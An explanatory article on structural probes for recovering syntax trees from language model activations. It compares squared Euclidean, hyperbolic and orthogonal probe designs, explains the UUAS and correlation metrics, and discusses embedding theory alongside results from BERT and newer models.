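# Squared Euclidean, hyperbolic and orthogonal probes for recovering syntax trees from language models

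## What does it mean to recover a syntax tree from a model's activations?

A structural probe is a small trained map used to recover a sentence's syntax tree from the vectors a language model computes for its words. The map is trained so that words close together in the tree end up close together in space. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, built the first one for the language models ELMo and BERT, and measured closeness by squared Euclidean distance. Some later researchers measured distance in hyperbolic space instead, a curved space with more room for branching. Others split the linear map into a rotation and a set of scalings, so that the same rotation could be used for several structures.

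ELMo and BERT learned from plain text, without syntax trees. If a probe can recover trees from their vectors, the models may have learned something like the structure that linguists annotate by hand. But the probe is trained on hand-annotated trees, so part of the structure it recovers may come from its own training.

### Activations and layers

A transformer, the type of network behind BERT and today's chat assistants, first splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. A stack of layers then changes these vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as adding two updates to every vector. An attention module brings in information from other positions in the sentence, and then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. The vector a model holds for a word at a given layer is the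 word's activation there. Before the first layer, the activation of "mice" reflects little beyond the word itself and perhaps its position. A few layers up, it can also carry information about who chased the mice.

BERT-base has 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation vector, while the larger GPT-J-6B has 28 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. When a model splits a word into several tokens, Hewitt and Manning average the tokens' vectors so that each word has one vector. ELMo is an older, recurrent network, but it also produces one vector per word at each layer, which is all a probe needs.

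Researchers usually fit a separate probe to each layer, because the layers differ considerably. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) trained structural probes on 13 open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In every model, tree recovery rose from the first layers to a plateau in the middle layers, then fell moderately towards the output.

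### A tree as a table of distances

A dependency tree has the words of a sentence as its nodes, and each edge links a word to the word it depends on. In "The cat chased mice yesterday", the verb "chased" is the root. Its subject "cat", its object "mice" and the adverb "yesterday" all depend on it, and "the" depends on "cat", so the tree has four edges.

The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. The tree depth of a word is the number of edges between it and the root. For this sentence the full table is:

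| | the | cat | chased | mice | yesterday | depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| chased | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| mice | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| yesterday | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Note that "mice" and "yesterday" stand side by side in the sentence but two edges apart in the tree.

The distances between words determine the tree's edges, but not their direction. Two words share an edge exactly when their distance is 1, so connecting every such pair rebuilds the tree. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) prove this in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* and add that the order of the distances from smallest to largest is enough to determine the tree. A probe can therefore get every distance wrong and still recover the correct tree, as long as it ranks the distances correctly.

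Distances don't determine which way the arrows point, because distance is symmetric. The same table would fit a tree with "cat" as its root and "chased" depending on it. Depth determines the direction, because the deeper of two linked words is the dependent. Hewitt and Manning therefore train a second probe, in which the squared length of a word's transformed vector approximates its depth. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) combines the two probes to extract directed trees.

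### From predicted distances back to a tree

A probe's predicted distances are decimals, and few equal 1. Here are the true distances again, next to invented predictions for two probes. Both columns of predictions could be squared distances between real points.

| Pair | True distance | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–chased | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| the–cat | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| chased–mice | 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
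| chased–yesterday | 1 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| mice–yesterday | 2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| cat–mice | 2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| the–chased | 2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| cat–yesterday | 2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| the–mice | 3 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| the–yesterday | 3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

A simple cut-off does not work for probe A. If every pair below 1.5 counts as an edge, "yesterday" is linked to nothing. If the cut-off is 2, "chased", "mice" and "yesterday" form a loop, which a tree cannot contain.

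The standard remedy is to take the minimum spanning tree, which connects every word without a loop and has the smallest total length. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) uses Kruskal's algorithm, which goes through the pairs from shortest to longest and keeps each one unless it would close a loop. Hall Maudslay and colleagues use Prim's algorithm, another method for the same task. For probe A, Kruskal's algorithm keeps cat–chased at 0.9, the–cat at 1.1, chased–mice at 1.2 and mice–yesterday at 1.6. These four edges connect all five words, so the algorithm stops before it reaches the true edge chased–yesterday, at 1.9.

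Three of the four true edges are in the recovered tree, so its undirected unlabelled attachment score, or UUAS, is 3/4 = 0.75. Over a whole corpus, with $E_s$ the true edges of sentence $s$ and $\hat{E}_s$ the recovered ones, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, write the score as

$$\text{UUAS} = \frac{\sum_s |E_s \cap \hat{E}_s|}{\sum_s |E_s|}.$$

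Direction does not count, nor does the type of relation, and by convention researchers leave out punctuation.

Probe A's tree joins each word to the next, from left to right. This chain does well on a short sentence like this one and fairly well on English generally. Hewitt and Manning found that it gets 48.9% of the edges right on newspaper text. A probe can therefore reach a UUAS of roughly 0.5 from word order alone. The error in the example is typical, since Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes more readily link words that are closer together in a sentence.

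### Three further scores, and why they can disagree

UUAS measures only how well a probe recovers which words are adjacent in the tree, while distance correlation (DSpr.) uses the distances between all pairs of words. For each word, we compute the Spearman correlation between its true and predicted distances to the other words, which compares the rank order of the distances and ignores their sizes. Hewitt and Manning average the results over sentences of equal length and then over all lengths from 5 to 50 words. This range excludes short sentences that are very easy and lengths that are too rare in the test data.

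The depth probe has two scores. Root accuracy is the share of sentences in which the word with the smallest predicted depth is the true root. Depth correlation, or NSpr., is the Spearman correlation between true and predicted depths, averaged over sentences in the same way. If a depth probe ranks the words of the running sentence, from shallow to deep, as *chased*, *cat*, *mice*, *yesterday*, *the*, it gets the root right and the correlation is 0.89. The correlation falls short of 1 because the probe ranks *cat*, *mice* and *yesterday* separately, while their true depths are all 1. If the probe swapped *chased* and *cat*, it would get the root wrong, but the correlation would only drop to 0.67.

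Probe B scores higher than probe A on UUAS but lower on distance correlation, so the choice of metric can change which probe ranks first. Probe B puts all four true edges at 1.0 and every other pair of words further apart, so its spanning tree is perfect and its UUAS is 1. But it places "the" closer to "mice" than to "chased", the reverse of the true tree. Its distance correlation on this sentence, excluding each word's distance to itself, is 0.60, while probe A reaches 0.84 despite its wrong edge.

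The same thing happens with real probes. Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained the same kind of linear map in two ways on multilingual BERT's activations in nine languages. The structural probe was trained to match every pairwise distance. The other map used an older parser's training objective, which only pushes the true tree to be the shortest spanning tree, so a rough division of word pairs into "near" and "far" was good enough. The parser-trained map had the higher UUAS in seven of the nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, while the structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. Each map did better on the score closest to its training objective. When they replaced each set of predictions with distances counted along the recovered tree, the average gap in correlation fell to 0.0006. They tentatively recommend UUAS because these results suggest that it may be easier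 to get the pairwise distances from a good tree than the other way round, and because researchers already know the score well. That seems reasonable for judging which edges are present, but a claim about the geometry of the whole sentence needs the all-pairs score as well, since two probes can recover identical trees and still predict very different distances between words that aren't adjacent in the tree.

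### What a probe is, and what should make it fail

A probe is a model trained to predict some property of the input from another model's activations, while that other model stays fixed. A parser also outputs syntax trees, but it is built to get as many of them right as possible, by whatever means. A probe is meant to reveal what the activations already contain, so its designers deliberately keep it weak. Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a deep network on top of the same activations would almost certainly parse better than their linear map. But it would also leave more doubt about whether the tree was already in the activations. Probes and parsers can still be very similar. The parser in the nine-language comparison had exactly as many trainable parameters as the probe, and Hall Maudslay and colleagues consider the researcher's intention the main difference.

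Using a weak probe doesn't guarantee that the syntax it recovers comes from the model, so researchers also run the probe on baseline embeddings, which are word vectors without information about sentence structure. A good probe should fail on these. The toughest baseline in the first paper passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through an untrained layer with random weights. The probe reached a UUAS of 59.8% on this baseline, compared with 77.0% on ELMo's trained first layer. Vigneaux and colleagues probed a model pre-trained on sentences with shuffled words. Its best UUAS was 9.3%, far below even the left-to-right chain, while BERT-base reached 81.5%.

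A control task keeps the activations but replaces the correct answers with random ones. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) assigns the same arbitrary answer to every occurrence of a word, such as always attaching "cat" to the first word of the sentence, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. A probe that does well on this task can memorise enough to make its score on real syntax suspect.

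### Two collections of trees

The true trees come mostly from two corpora. The Penn Treebank contains Wall Street Journal text, and its usual training portion has 39,832 sentences. Its annotators drew phrase-structure trees, which probing researchers convert into dependency trees in the Stanford Dependencies scheme. The Universal Dependencies English Web Treebank has 254,820 words in 16,622 sentences from weblogs, newsgroups, emails, reviews and other web text, according to Universal Dependencies' *UD English EWT*. Annotators marked its relations by hand directly in the Universal Dependencies scheme. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020), which proposed the rotation-and-scaling probe, uses the English Web Treebank.

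The two schemes sometimes assign different trees to the same sentence. In "slept in the garden", Stanford Dependencies attach "garden" to "in", while Universal Dependencies attach "in" to "garden" and "garden" directly to "slept". The "true" tree is therefore partly a convention, and scores from the two corpora are not directly comparable. On the Penn Treebank, Vigneaux and colleagues report peak UUAS between 0.76 and 0.82 for five models. On the Web Treebank, Chen and Chin report 0.56 to 0.67 for 13 mostly newer models. The models, texts and annotation schemes all differ between these studies, so the lower scores do not show that the newer models encode less syntax.

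### The model or the probe?

Even on one corpus, a score depends on both the activations and the probe. Suppose a probe with hyperbolic distance recovers more edges from the same layer of BERT than one with squared Euclidean distance. BERT may arrange its words in a way that hyperbolic distance describes better. Or the hyperbolic probe may be more flexible, easier to train, or better suited to the scoring method, in which case it might have gained as much on activations arranged quite differently.

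Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a plain-language companion to the first paper, explains that a probe can only show whether a model encodes syntax "in a manner extractable by my probe", not whether the model has learned syntax. In 2026, Vigneaux and colleagues still considered it unproven that models use what probes extract. Comparisons between geometries are even harder to interpret because the activations stay the same and only the probe changes. If a different distance fits better, it is unclear whether that reveals something about the model or only about the probe.

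## Why does the original probe square the Euclidean distance?

Squaring the Euclidean distance makes it possible to match the distances in any dependency tree exactly. Without squaring, no arrangement of points, in any number of dimensions, has distances equal to the tree distances in "The cat chased mice yesterday". Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in their experiments, and a geometrical explanation came later.

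### One matrix for every sentence

The probe is a single matrix $B$. If the activations are lists of $m$ numbers, $B$ has $m$ columns and $k$ rows, where $k$ is the rank. For two words with activations $h_i$ and $h_j$, the predicted tree distance is

$$\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big).$$

The probe subtracts one activation from the other, multiplies the difference by $B$ to get $k$ numbers, and adds up their squares. For BERT-base at rank 64, $B$ has 64 × 768 = 49,152 entries, which are the probe's only parameters. The same $B$ is used for every sentence in the corpus, so the probe can't arrange the words of each sentence arbitrarily.

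Multiplying out the brackets gives the equivalent form $(h_i-h_j)^\top A\,(h_i-h_j)$, where $A=B^\top B$. This form leaves the activations unchanged and uses $A$ to define a new distance between them. Training the probe therefore means finding the part of the space that encodes syntax or, equivalently, finding the distance on the whole space that best fits the trees. When $k$ is smaller than $m$, differences along some directions don't affect the distance, so two different activations can be at distance zero.

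To find $B$, Hewitt and Manning minimise

$$\sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(w_i,w_j)-\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2\,\Big|,$$

where $d_T$ is the tree distance and $|s|$ the number of words in sentence $s$. This is an L1 loss: it adds up absolute errors, so an error of 2 costs twice as much as an error of 1, not four times as much. Dividing by $|s|^2$ keeps long sentences, which have many more word pairs, from dominating.

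The depth probe has its own matrix $B$, trained in the same way so that $\|Bh_i\|^2$ approximates the depth of word $i$. The root has depth 0, so a good depth probe maps the root's activation close to the origin.

Stanford NLP's companion article reports that squaring "performs considerably better in practice", and the paper says much the same, but neither gives scores for an unsquared version. The claim is puzzling at first, because UUAS and distance correlation depend only on the order of the predicted distances. Anyone can take the square root of every prediction after training, as the paper points out, and neither score will change.

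So the difference must arise during training. A squared distance of $d$ is an ordinary distance of $\sqrt{d}$, so the squared probe is trained to put neighbours at distance 1, words two edges apart at 1.41 and words four edges apart at 2. An unsquared probe would be trained to put them at 1, 2 and 4. Hewitt and Manning suggest that the gradients of the loss may matter, or that one function may match the exact values more easily, but they leave the question to future work.

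### Straight lines and right angles

*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif et al., 2019) addressed this question a few months later. Its argument requires only one word with three neighbours in the syntax tree, such as "chased" with "cat", "mice" and "yesterday". Each neighbour is one edge from "chased", and any two of them are two edges apart.

Ordinary Euclidean distances can't match these numbers. "Cat" and "mice" would each have to be 1 from "chased" and 2 from each other, so "chased" would have to be the midpoint between them. It would also have to be the midpoint between "cat" and "yesterday". That would put "mice" and "yesterday" at the same point, although the tree puts them two edges apart. More dimensions don't help, because only one point can be directly opposite "cat" at the same distance from "chased". Euclidean distances can match a tree exactly only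 if it is a chain, in which no word has more than two neighbours.

With squared distances, the sum 1 + 1 = 2 is Pythagoras' theorem. The squared distances add up this way when the lines from "chased" to its neighbours meet at right angles, and a space can fit as many mutually perpendicular lines as it has dimensions.

This suggests a way to build any tree. Put the root at the origin and give every edge its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. Then place each word at the position of the word it depends on, plus the vector of the edge between them. For the running sentence:

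| Word | Position | Coordinates | Squared length | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chased | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| cat | e₁ | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| the | e₁ + e₂ | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| mice | e₃ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| yesterday | e₄ | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The difference between "the" and "mice" is (1, 1, −1, 0), which has squared length 3, and the words are three edges apart in the tree. The difference between "mice" and "yesterday" is (0, 0, 1, −1), which has squared length 2, and they are two edges apart. The squared length also equals the number of edges for the other eight pairs.

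In any tree, each edge can be represented as a step of length 1 perpendicular to all the others. The path between two words $d$ edges apart then consists of $d$ perpendicular steps, so their squared distance is $d$. A tree with $n$ words has $n-1$ edges, so it fits in $n-1$ dimensions. Coenen and colleagues call this a Pythagorean embedding and mention an independent version of the theorem by Hiroshi Maehara.

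The last two columns of the table agree because the root is at the origin. So in the ideal case, one matrix could provide both distances and depths. Hewitt and Manning trained a separate matrix for each, and *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* lists a single combined transformation among its ideas for future work.

The power 2 is the smallest that allows an exact fit for every tree. Coenen and colleagues prove that for any power below 2 some tree does not fit, and their example is again a word with many neighbours. If $k$ points all lie at distance 1 from a centre, at least two of them have a squared distance of no more than $2+2/(k-1)$ between them. With the power 1.5, every two neighbours of the same word would need a squared distance of about 2.52. Among five neighbours, at least one pair has a squared distance of 2.5 or less, so a verb with five neighbours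 already rules this power out. Above 2 an exact fit always exists, by a 1937 result of the mathematician Isaac Schoenberg, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of it.

A drawback of squaring is that squared distances can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For points on a line at 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance is 1 for each short step but 4 for the whole way. The rule fails whenever the angle at the middle point is wider than a right angle. Distances in a tree always satisfy the rule, so a probe can predict distances that no tree could have. This doesn't affect the spanning tree, which depends only on the order of the distances, and taking square roots restores a proper distance. But it would be a mistake to read the raw predictions as path lengths.

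### Do trees fit Euclidean space?

Researchers who argue for hyperbolic space often start from the claim that trees do not fit Euclidean space, which is correct for ordinary distances. Mathematicians have measured how bad the misfit is using distortion. An embedding has distortion $D$ if, after rescaling, no distance is too short and none is more than $D$ times too long. "Chased" and its three neighbours can be embedded with a fairly low distortion of 1.155. If the neighbours are placed at 120° to each other, each 1.155 from "chased" instead of 1, they are exactly 2 apart, as they are in the tree.

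Distortion is greater for larger trees. Jean Bourgain proved that for a complete binary tree of depth $k$, in which every node above the bottom has two children, the distortion grows like $\sqrt{\log k}$, as *Trees and Markov convexity* (2007) recounts. The survey *Finite metric spaces* gives Jiří Matoušek's matching result that every tree with $n$ nodes has an embedding with distortion of at most the order of $\sqrt{\log\log n}$. *Euclidean Embeddings of Acyclic Hypergraph Line Metrics* (2026) still relies on the same lower bound for binary trees. These results allow any number of dimensions, so the distortion has no upper limit as trees grow, but it increases extremely slowly. Doubling $\sqrt{\log k}$ means raising $k$ to the fourth power, for example from a depth of 5 to 625, so few sentences are long enough for the increase to matter much.

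Squared Euclidean distances can match the distances in a tree exactly, given enough dimensions. Coenen and colleagues propose Pythagorean embeddings as an alternative to methods that require hyperbolic geometry. The case for hyperbolic probes therefore has to rest on another advantage, such as how much tree structure they can represent in few dimensions.

The exact fit may not be why squaring worked better. Even with ordinary distances, the Pythagorean arrangement ranks all pairs of words correctly by distance and would score perfectly on UUAS and distance correlation. The 120° arrangement also gives the correct spanning tree. No arrangement brings the unsquared loss to zero, but the ones that minimize it may or may not be worse for recovering trees. Coenen and colleagues offer their argument as a reason why squaring may be natural, but they did not train the two versions side by side. The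 H-probe, a later design, uses unsquared distance.

### When there are fewer dimensions than edges

Matching every distance in a tree of $n$ words exactly requires $n-1$ dimensions, because the edges have to be mutually perpendicular. A probe of rank 64 therefore has enough dimensions for any tree of up to 65 words, and a probe of rank 10 for any tree of up to 11.

The spanning tree can be correct even when the distances are wrong. In a plane, the three neighbours of "chased" can sit at distance 1 from it, 120° apart, which makes the squared distances between them 3 instead of 2. The spanning tree is still correct. With six neighbours spaced 60° apart, each is as close to the next as to the word in the middle, so the spanning tree depends on how ties are broken.

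In higher dimensions, accuracy falls more gradually because random directions are nearly perpendicular. Coenen and colleagues use this property in their random branch embedding, which gives each edge an independent random vector with an average squared length of 1. In $d$ dimensions, two words $m$ edges apart then have an average squared distance of $m$, with a standard deviation of $m\sqrt{2/d}$. (The paper prints a different expression, which does not follow from its definitions.) With 64 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.18 for words one edge apart and 0.35 for words two edges apart, so the two sets of squared distances overlap only a little. With 1,024 dimensions, it falls to 0.04 and 0.09. A network could build this embedding from local information, without needing the layout of the whole sentence.

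In practice a probe needs few dimensions. When Hewitt and Manning varied the rank, they found no further gain in UUAS beyond a rank of 64 or 128 for ELMo, BERT-base or BERT-large, whose activations have 768 or 1,024 dimensions. In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) found the same for a version of BERT trained on 104 languages. The plateau begins at about the number of dimensions a Pythagorean embedding needs to fit nearly every sentence, though this may be a coincidence.

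A probe can fail to recover syntax trees even when the word vectors have enough dimensions to represent them. ELMo's context-free word vectors have 1,024 dimensions, more than enough for any sentence in the corpus, but the full-rank probe recovers only 26.8% of the edges from them. The construction with perpendicular vectors can place each word anywhere, whereas the probe can only transform the model's activations with one matrix shared across all sentences.

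### How close BERT comes to the ideal

Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's trained matrix to layer 16 of BERT-large and drew the resulting points in two dimensions. For comparison, they drew an exact Pythagorean embedding of the same tree, a random branch embedding and, as a control, randomly placed points. BERT's trees looked much like the Pythagorean and random branch embeddings, though prepositions tended to lie closer than expected to related words.

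Coenen and colleagues also measured the average squared length of each type of edge, which would be 1 in a perfect fit. It ranged from about 1.2 for verb particles and adverbial clauses to about 2.5 for passive auxiliaries and fixed expressions of several words. They take such systematic differences as a sign that BERT's syntax has a quantitative side that dependency trees leave out. The differences could also arise because a probe trained on all pairs at once has to accept larger errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others. Longer edges are not necessarily recovered worse. Vigneaux and colleagues, who scored each relation separately on BERT-base, found that passive auxiliaries and fixed expressions were among the best recovered relations and adverbial clauses were the worst.

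Chen and Chin tested the same idea with controlled sentences. They wrote 1,000 sets of three questions, such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?". In their analysis, the pronoun and the verb after it are one edge apart in all three, so a probe that reproduced only tree distances would predict the same distance in each. In all 13 models, at most layers, the predicted distance was shorter in "he ate" than in "him eat", and longer in "him to eat". The differences were typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

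Their preferred explanation comes from Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program, in which grammar builds sentences in self-contained stretches called phases. In a finite clause like "he ate", the pronoun and the verb are in the same phase, while in "him to eat" a phase boundary separates them. To rule out the higher verb's meaning as the cause, they compared "expect he ate" with "expect him to eat" and found the same ordering in every model. They also replaced the higher verb's activation with one from another type of question, without changing the sentence's words. In 8 of the 13 models, all the measured distances then moved in the direction the theory predicts.

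The annotation of the training data may offer a simpler explanation than phases. Chen and Chin checked the distances by running an automatic parser on their own questions, but the probes had learned from the hand-annotated Web Treebank. If its annotators attach "him" to the higher verb in "see him eat" and "expect him to eat", the pronoun is two edges from "eat" there but only one edge from "ate" in "he ate". A probe that had learned this convention would predict a shorter distance in the finite clause even if phases played no role, and the extra word "to" could account for the longer distance in "expect him to eat". Chen and Chin mention this analysis of the pronoun in a footnote, but they rely on the parser's output, in which the distance stays constant.

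### Scores in 2019 and since

On the Penn Treebank, Hewitt and Manning reported these results for full-rank probes:

| Activations | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root accuracy (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (left-to-right chain) | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo, context-free word vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| The same, averaged over nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
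| The same, through an untrained layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

Even context-free vectors give the right root in over half of the sentences, presumably because the root is usually a verb and a word's own vector is enough to identify verbs.

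The probe has changed little since. Chen and Chin still used squared distance and the L1 loss, at rank 64, to probe 13 newer models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models' peak UUAS of 0.56 to 0.67 on the Web Treebank and peak distance correlation of 0.65 to 0.76 are both well below BERT's in 2019.

The annotation scheme can't be the whole explanation, because Chi and colleagues also used Universal Dependencies and reached a UUAS of 80.1% and a correlation of 0.82 for English with multilingual BERT. Reading direction doesn't seem to fully explain it either. The 13 newer models process text from left to right, so a word's activation contains nothing about the words that follow, while BERT's activations include context from both sides. But GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B also read from left to right, and Vigneaux and colleagues got 0.776 and 0.783 from them on the Penn Treebank, only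 three or four points below BERT-base.

The weakest of the 13 models scores slightly below the 57.4% that Chi and colleagues got from multilingual BERT after randomising its attention layers. A modern language model is unlikely to hold less syntax than that randomised model. Differences in how the researchers trained and evaluated the probes seem a likelier cause, such as Chen and Chin's rescaling of the activations before training. Chen and Chin point out that their argument relies on comparing distances within one probe, not on the probe's overall score.

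Even with identical training, scores from different treebanks would not be comparable, because some treebanks' trees are harder to recover than others. The left-to-right chain, which uses no language model, gets 48.9% of the edges right on the Penn Treebank but 41.5% on Chi and colleagues' English trees. BERT-base's 79.8% on the Penn Treebank is therefore 31 points above the chain, while multilingual BERT's nearly equal 80.1% on Chi and colleagues' trees is 39 points above it.

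Part of the difference comes from the annotation scheme. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* compares two schemes in 13 languages, using the same sentences and models for both. One is Universal Dependencies, and the other is SUD, a variant that makes function words such as prepositions the heads of their phrases. The probes fitted Universal Dependencies better overall, especially in languages with many function words, where the SUD trees are much taller. They fitted SUD better in Basque, and neither scheme fitted clearly better in Finnish, Korean or Turkish.

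A corpus with many long, nested sentences will also lower any model's score. Probes do worse on words that are far apart, and Diego-Simón and colleagues found that accuracy on the Web Treebank falls as the head of a relation lies deeper in the tree. At depth 10, the probe did no better than the raw activations without any trained matrix.

Probes trained on the same corpus can also be trained to recover different trees. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained squared-distance probes of rank 256 on 32 models, using sentences from the Penn Treebank. But their trees came from an automatic parser that follows Universal Dependencies, so their scores are based on different trees from the 2019 scores.

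## How does a hyperbolic probe work, and what does it change?

Like the original probe, a hyperbolic probe uses a matrix to project each activation into a smaller space, but it then measures the distances between words as if that space were curved. The best-known example is the Poincaré probe, which Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*. Its equations look much more complicated than Hewitt and Manning's, but most of the added steps cancel out, leaving one matrix and a fixed distance formula. The curvature affects the distances between pairs of words but makes no difference for depth.

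### Room for a growing tree

On flat paper, a circle's circumference is $2\pi r$, so each extra unit of radius adds $2\pi$. In the hyperbolic plane with curvature −1, the circumference is $2\pi\sinh r$, and beyond the first few units each extra unit of radius multiplies it by about 2.7. Trees also grow exponentially, and in a full binary tree each level has twice as many nodes as the one above it.

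Suppose we draw a binary tree by putting the nodes of depth $r$ on a circle of radius $r$ around the root. The table shows how much of the circumference each node gets.

| Depth | Nodes at that depth | Space per node, flat plane | Space per node, hyperbolic plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.14 | 3.69 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.98 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.06 | 67.6 |

Chen and colleagues say they tried a hyperbolic probe mainly because a tree's nodes soon crowd together in the flat plane but have more and more room in the hyperbolic plane. Adding dimensions to flat space postpones the crowding but doesn't prevent it, because the volume of a ball in flat space grows only as a power of its radius.

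Small regions of hyperbolic space are almost flat, and the curvature becomes noticeable only over longer distances. Changing the scale of a drawing in hyperbolic space therefore changes its geometry, unlike on flat paper.

### Distances in the Poincaré ball

The Poincaré ball represents hyperbolic space as the inside of an ordinary ball of radius 1. Its distances grow without limit towards the edge, so no point inside the ball is a finite distance from the edge. For curvature −1, Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Neural Networks*, give the distance between two points as

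$$d(x,y)=\operatorname{arcosh}\!\left(1+\frac{2\,\|x-y\|^2}{(1-\|x\|^2)(1-\|y\|^2)}\right).$$

The numerator is the ordinary squared distance. The denominator shrinks as either point approaches the edge, which makes the hyperbolic distance larger.

Take the points (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Their ordinary squared distance is 0.5, and each factor in the denominator is 0.75. The expression in brackets is 1 + 1/0.5625 = 2.78, so the hyperbolic distance is 1.68. Each point is 1.10 from the centre, so a detour through the centre would be 2.20 long. If we move both points outwards in the same directions, the direct route saves less and less:

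| Ordinary distance from centre | Hyperbolic distance from centre | Direct route | Route through the centre | Direct route as share of detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.68 | 2.20 | 76% |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 5.20 | 5.89 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 5.29 | 9.89 | 10.59 | 93% |

In flat space the share would stay at 71%. Far from the centre of the hyperbolic ball, the shortest route between two points is almost as long as the route through the centre, however small the angle between them. De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*, single out this property as what makes hyperbolic space suitable for trees, because the only route between two siblings in a tree goes through their parent.

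### Any tree in two dimensions, at a price in precision

*Low Distortion Delaunay Embedding of Trees in Hyperbolic Plane* (Sarkar, 2011) proves that any finite tree can be embedded in the hyperbolic plane with distortion below $1+\varepsilon$, for any positive $\varepsilon$. The embedding scales every edge length by the same factor, and only distances between non-adjacent nodes come out slightly too short. The minimum spanning tree of the embedded points is the original tree. In the flat plane, points with this minimum spanning tree are guaranteed to exist only if each node of the tree has at most five neighbours.

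The construction places the root at the centre and spaces its children evenly on a circle around it. To place the next generation, it moves one of the children to the centre with a reflection that preserves all hyperbolic distances. It then places that child's own children on a circle around it, leaving a gap for the parent, and applies the same reflection to move everything back. It repeats these steps until every node has a place.

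Sarkar makes all the edges longer to reduce the distortion. In the example of "chased" and its neighbours "cat", "mice" and "yesterday", placing the neighbours 120° apart gives a distortion of 1.155 in the flat plane, whatever the edge length. In the hyperbolic plane, the distortion is 1.119 for edges of length 1, 1.050 for length 3 and 1.015 for length 10.

The gap between the two planes widens as trees get larger. *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees* (2003) proves that any tree with $n$ nodes can be drawn in the flat plane with distortion of order $\sqrt n$, and that some trees allow nothing better. In high-dimensional flat space, distortion grows extremely slowly, so the gap with the hyperbolic plane is much smaller.

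Long edges require very precise coordinates, because they push points towards the boundary of the ball. Rounding a coordinate such as 0.99999999 to 1 would put the point at infinity. De Sa and colleagues show that a distance of $d$ takes roughly $d$ bits to represent, whereas in flat space it takes about $\log d$. With edges of length 10, a path of 50 edges would need about 500 bits per number, but ordinary computer arithmetic uses 32 or 64.

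De Sa and colleagues ran into this problem with WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Their version of Sarkar's construction reached a mean average precision of 0.989 in two dimensions. This score measures how reliably each node's nearest points are its true neighbours. An earlier method, which learned its embedding by gradient descent, had reached 0.87 with 200 dimensions. But the two-dimensional embedding needed almost 500 bits per number, while 32 bits were enough with ten dimensions.

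The number of bits needed grows with the logarithm of the largest number of neighbours but in direct proportion to the longest path. Long chains therefore need the most bits, even though a chain fits on a straight line in flat space. Adding dimensions improves the bound given in *Representation Tradeoffs* and restated in *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space* (2025), but only until the number of dimensions passes the logarithm of the largest number of neighbours plus one. For a tree in which no word has more than ten neighbours, that limit is between three and four dimensions.

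### Would a hierarchy be easier to learn from hyperbolic vectors?

Sarkar's theorem concerns how well a tree fits in hyperbolic space. In *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning*, Rawal and Vishwanath (2026) study how many examples a learner needs to make decisions about a hierarchy, given vectors that represent it. The learner already knows the right category at one level and has to learn to choose the correct subcategory at the next from examples, some of which are mislabeled.

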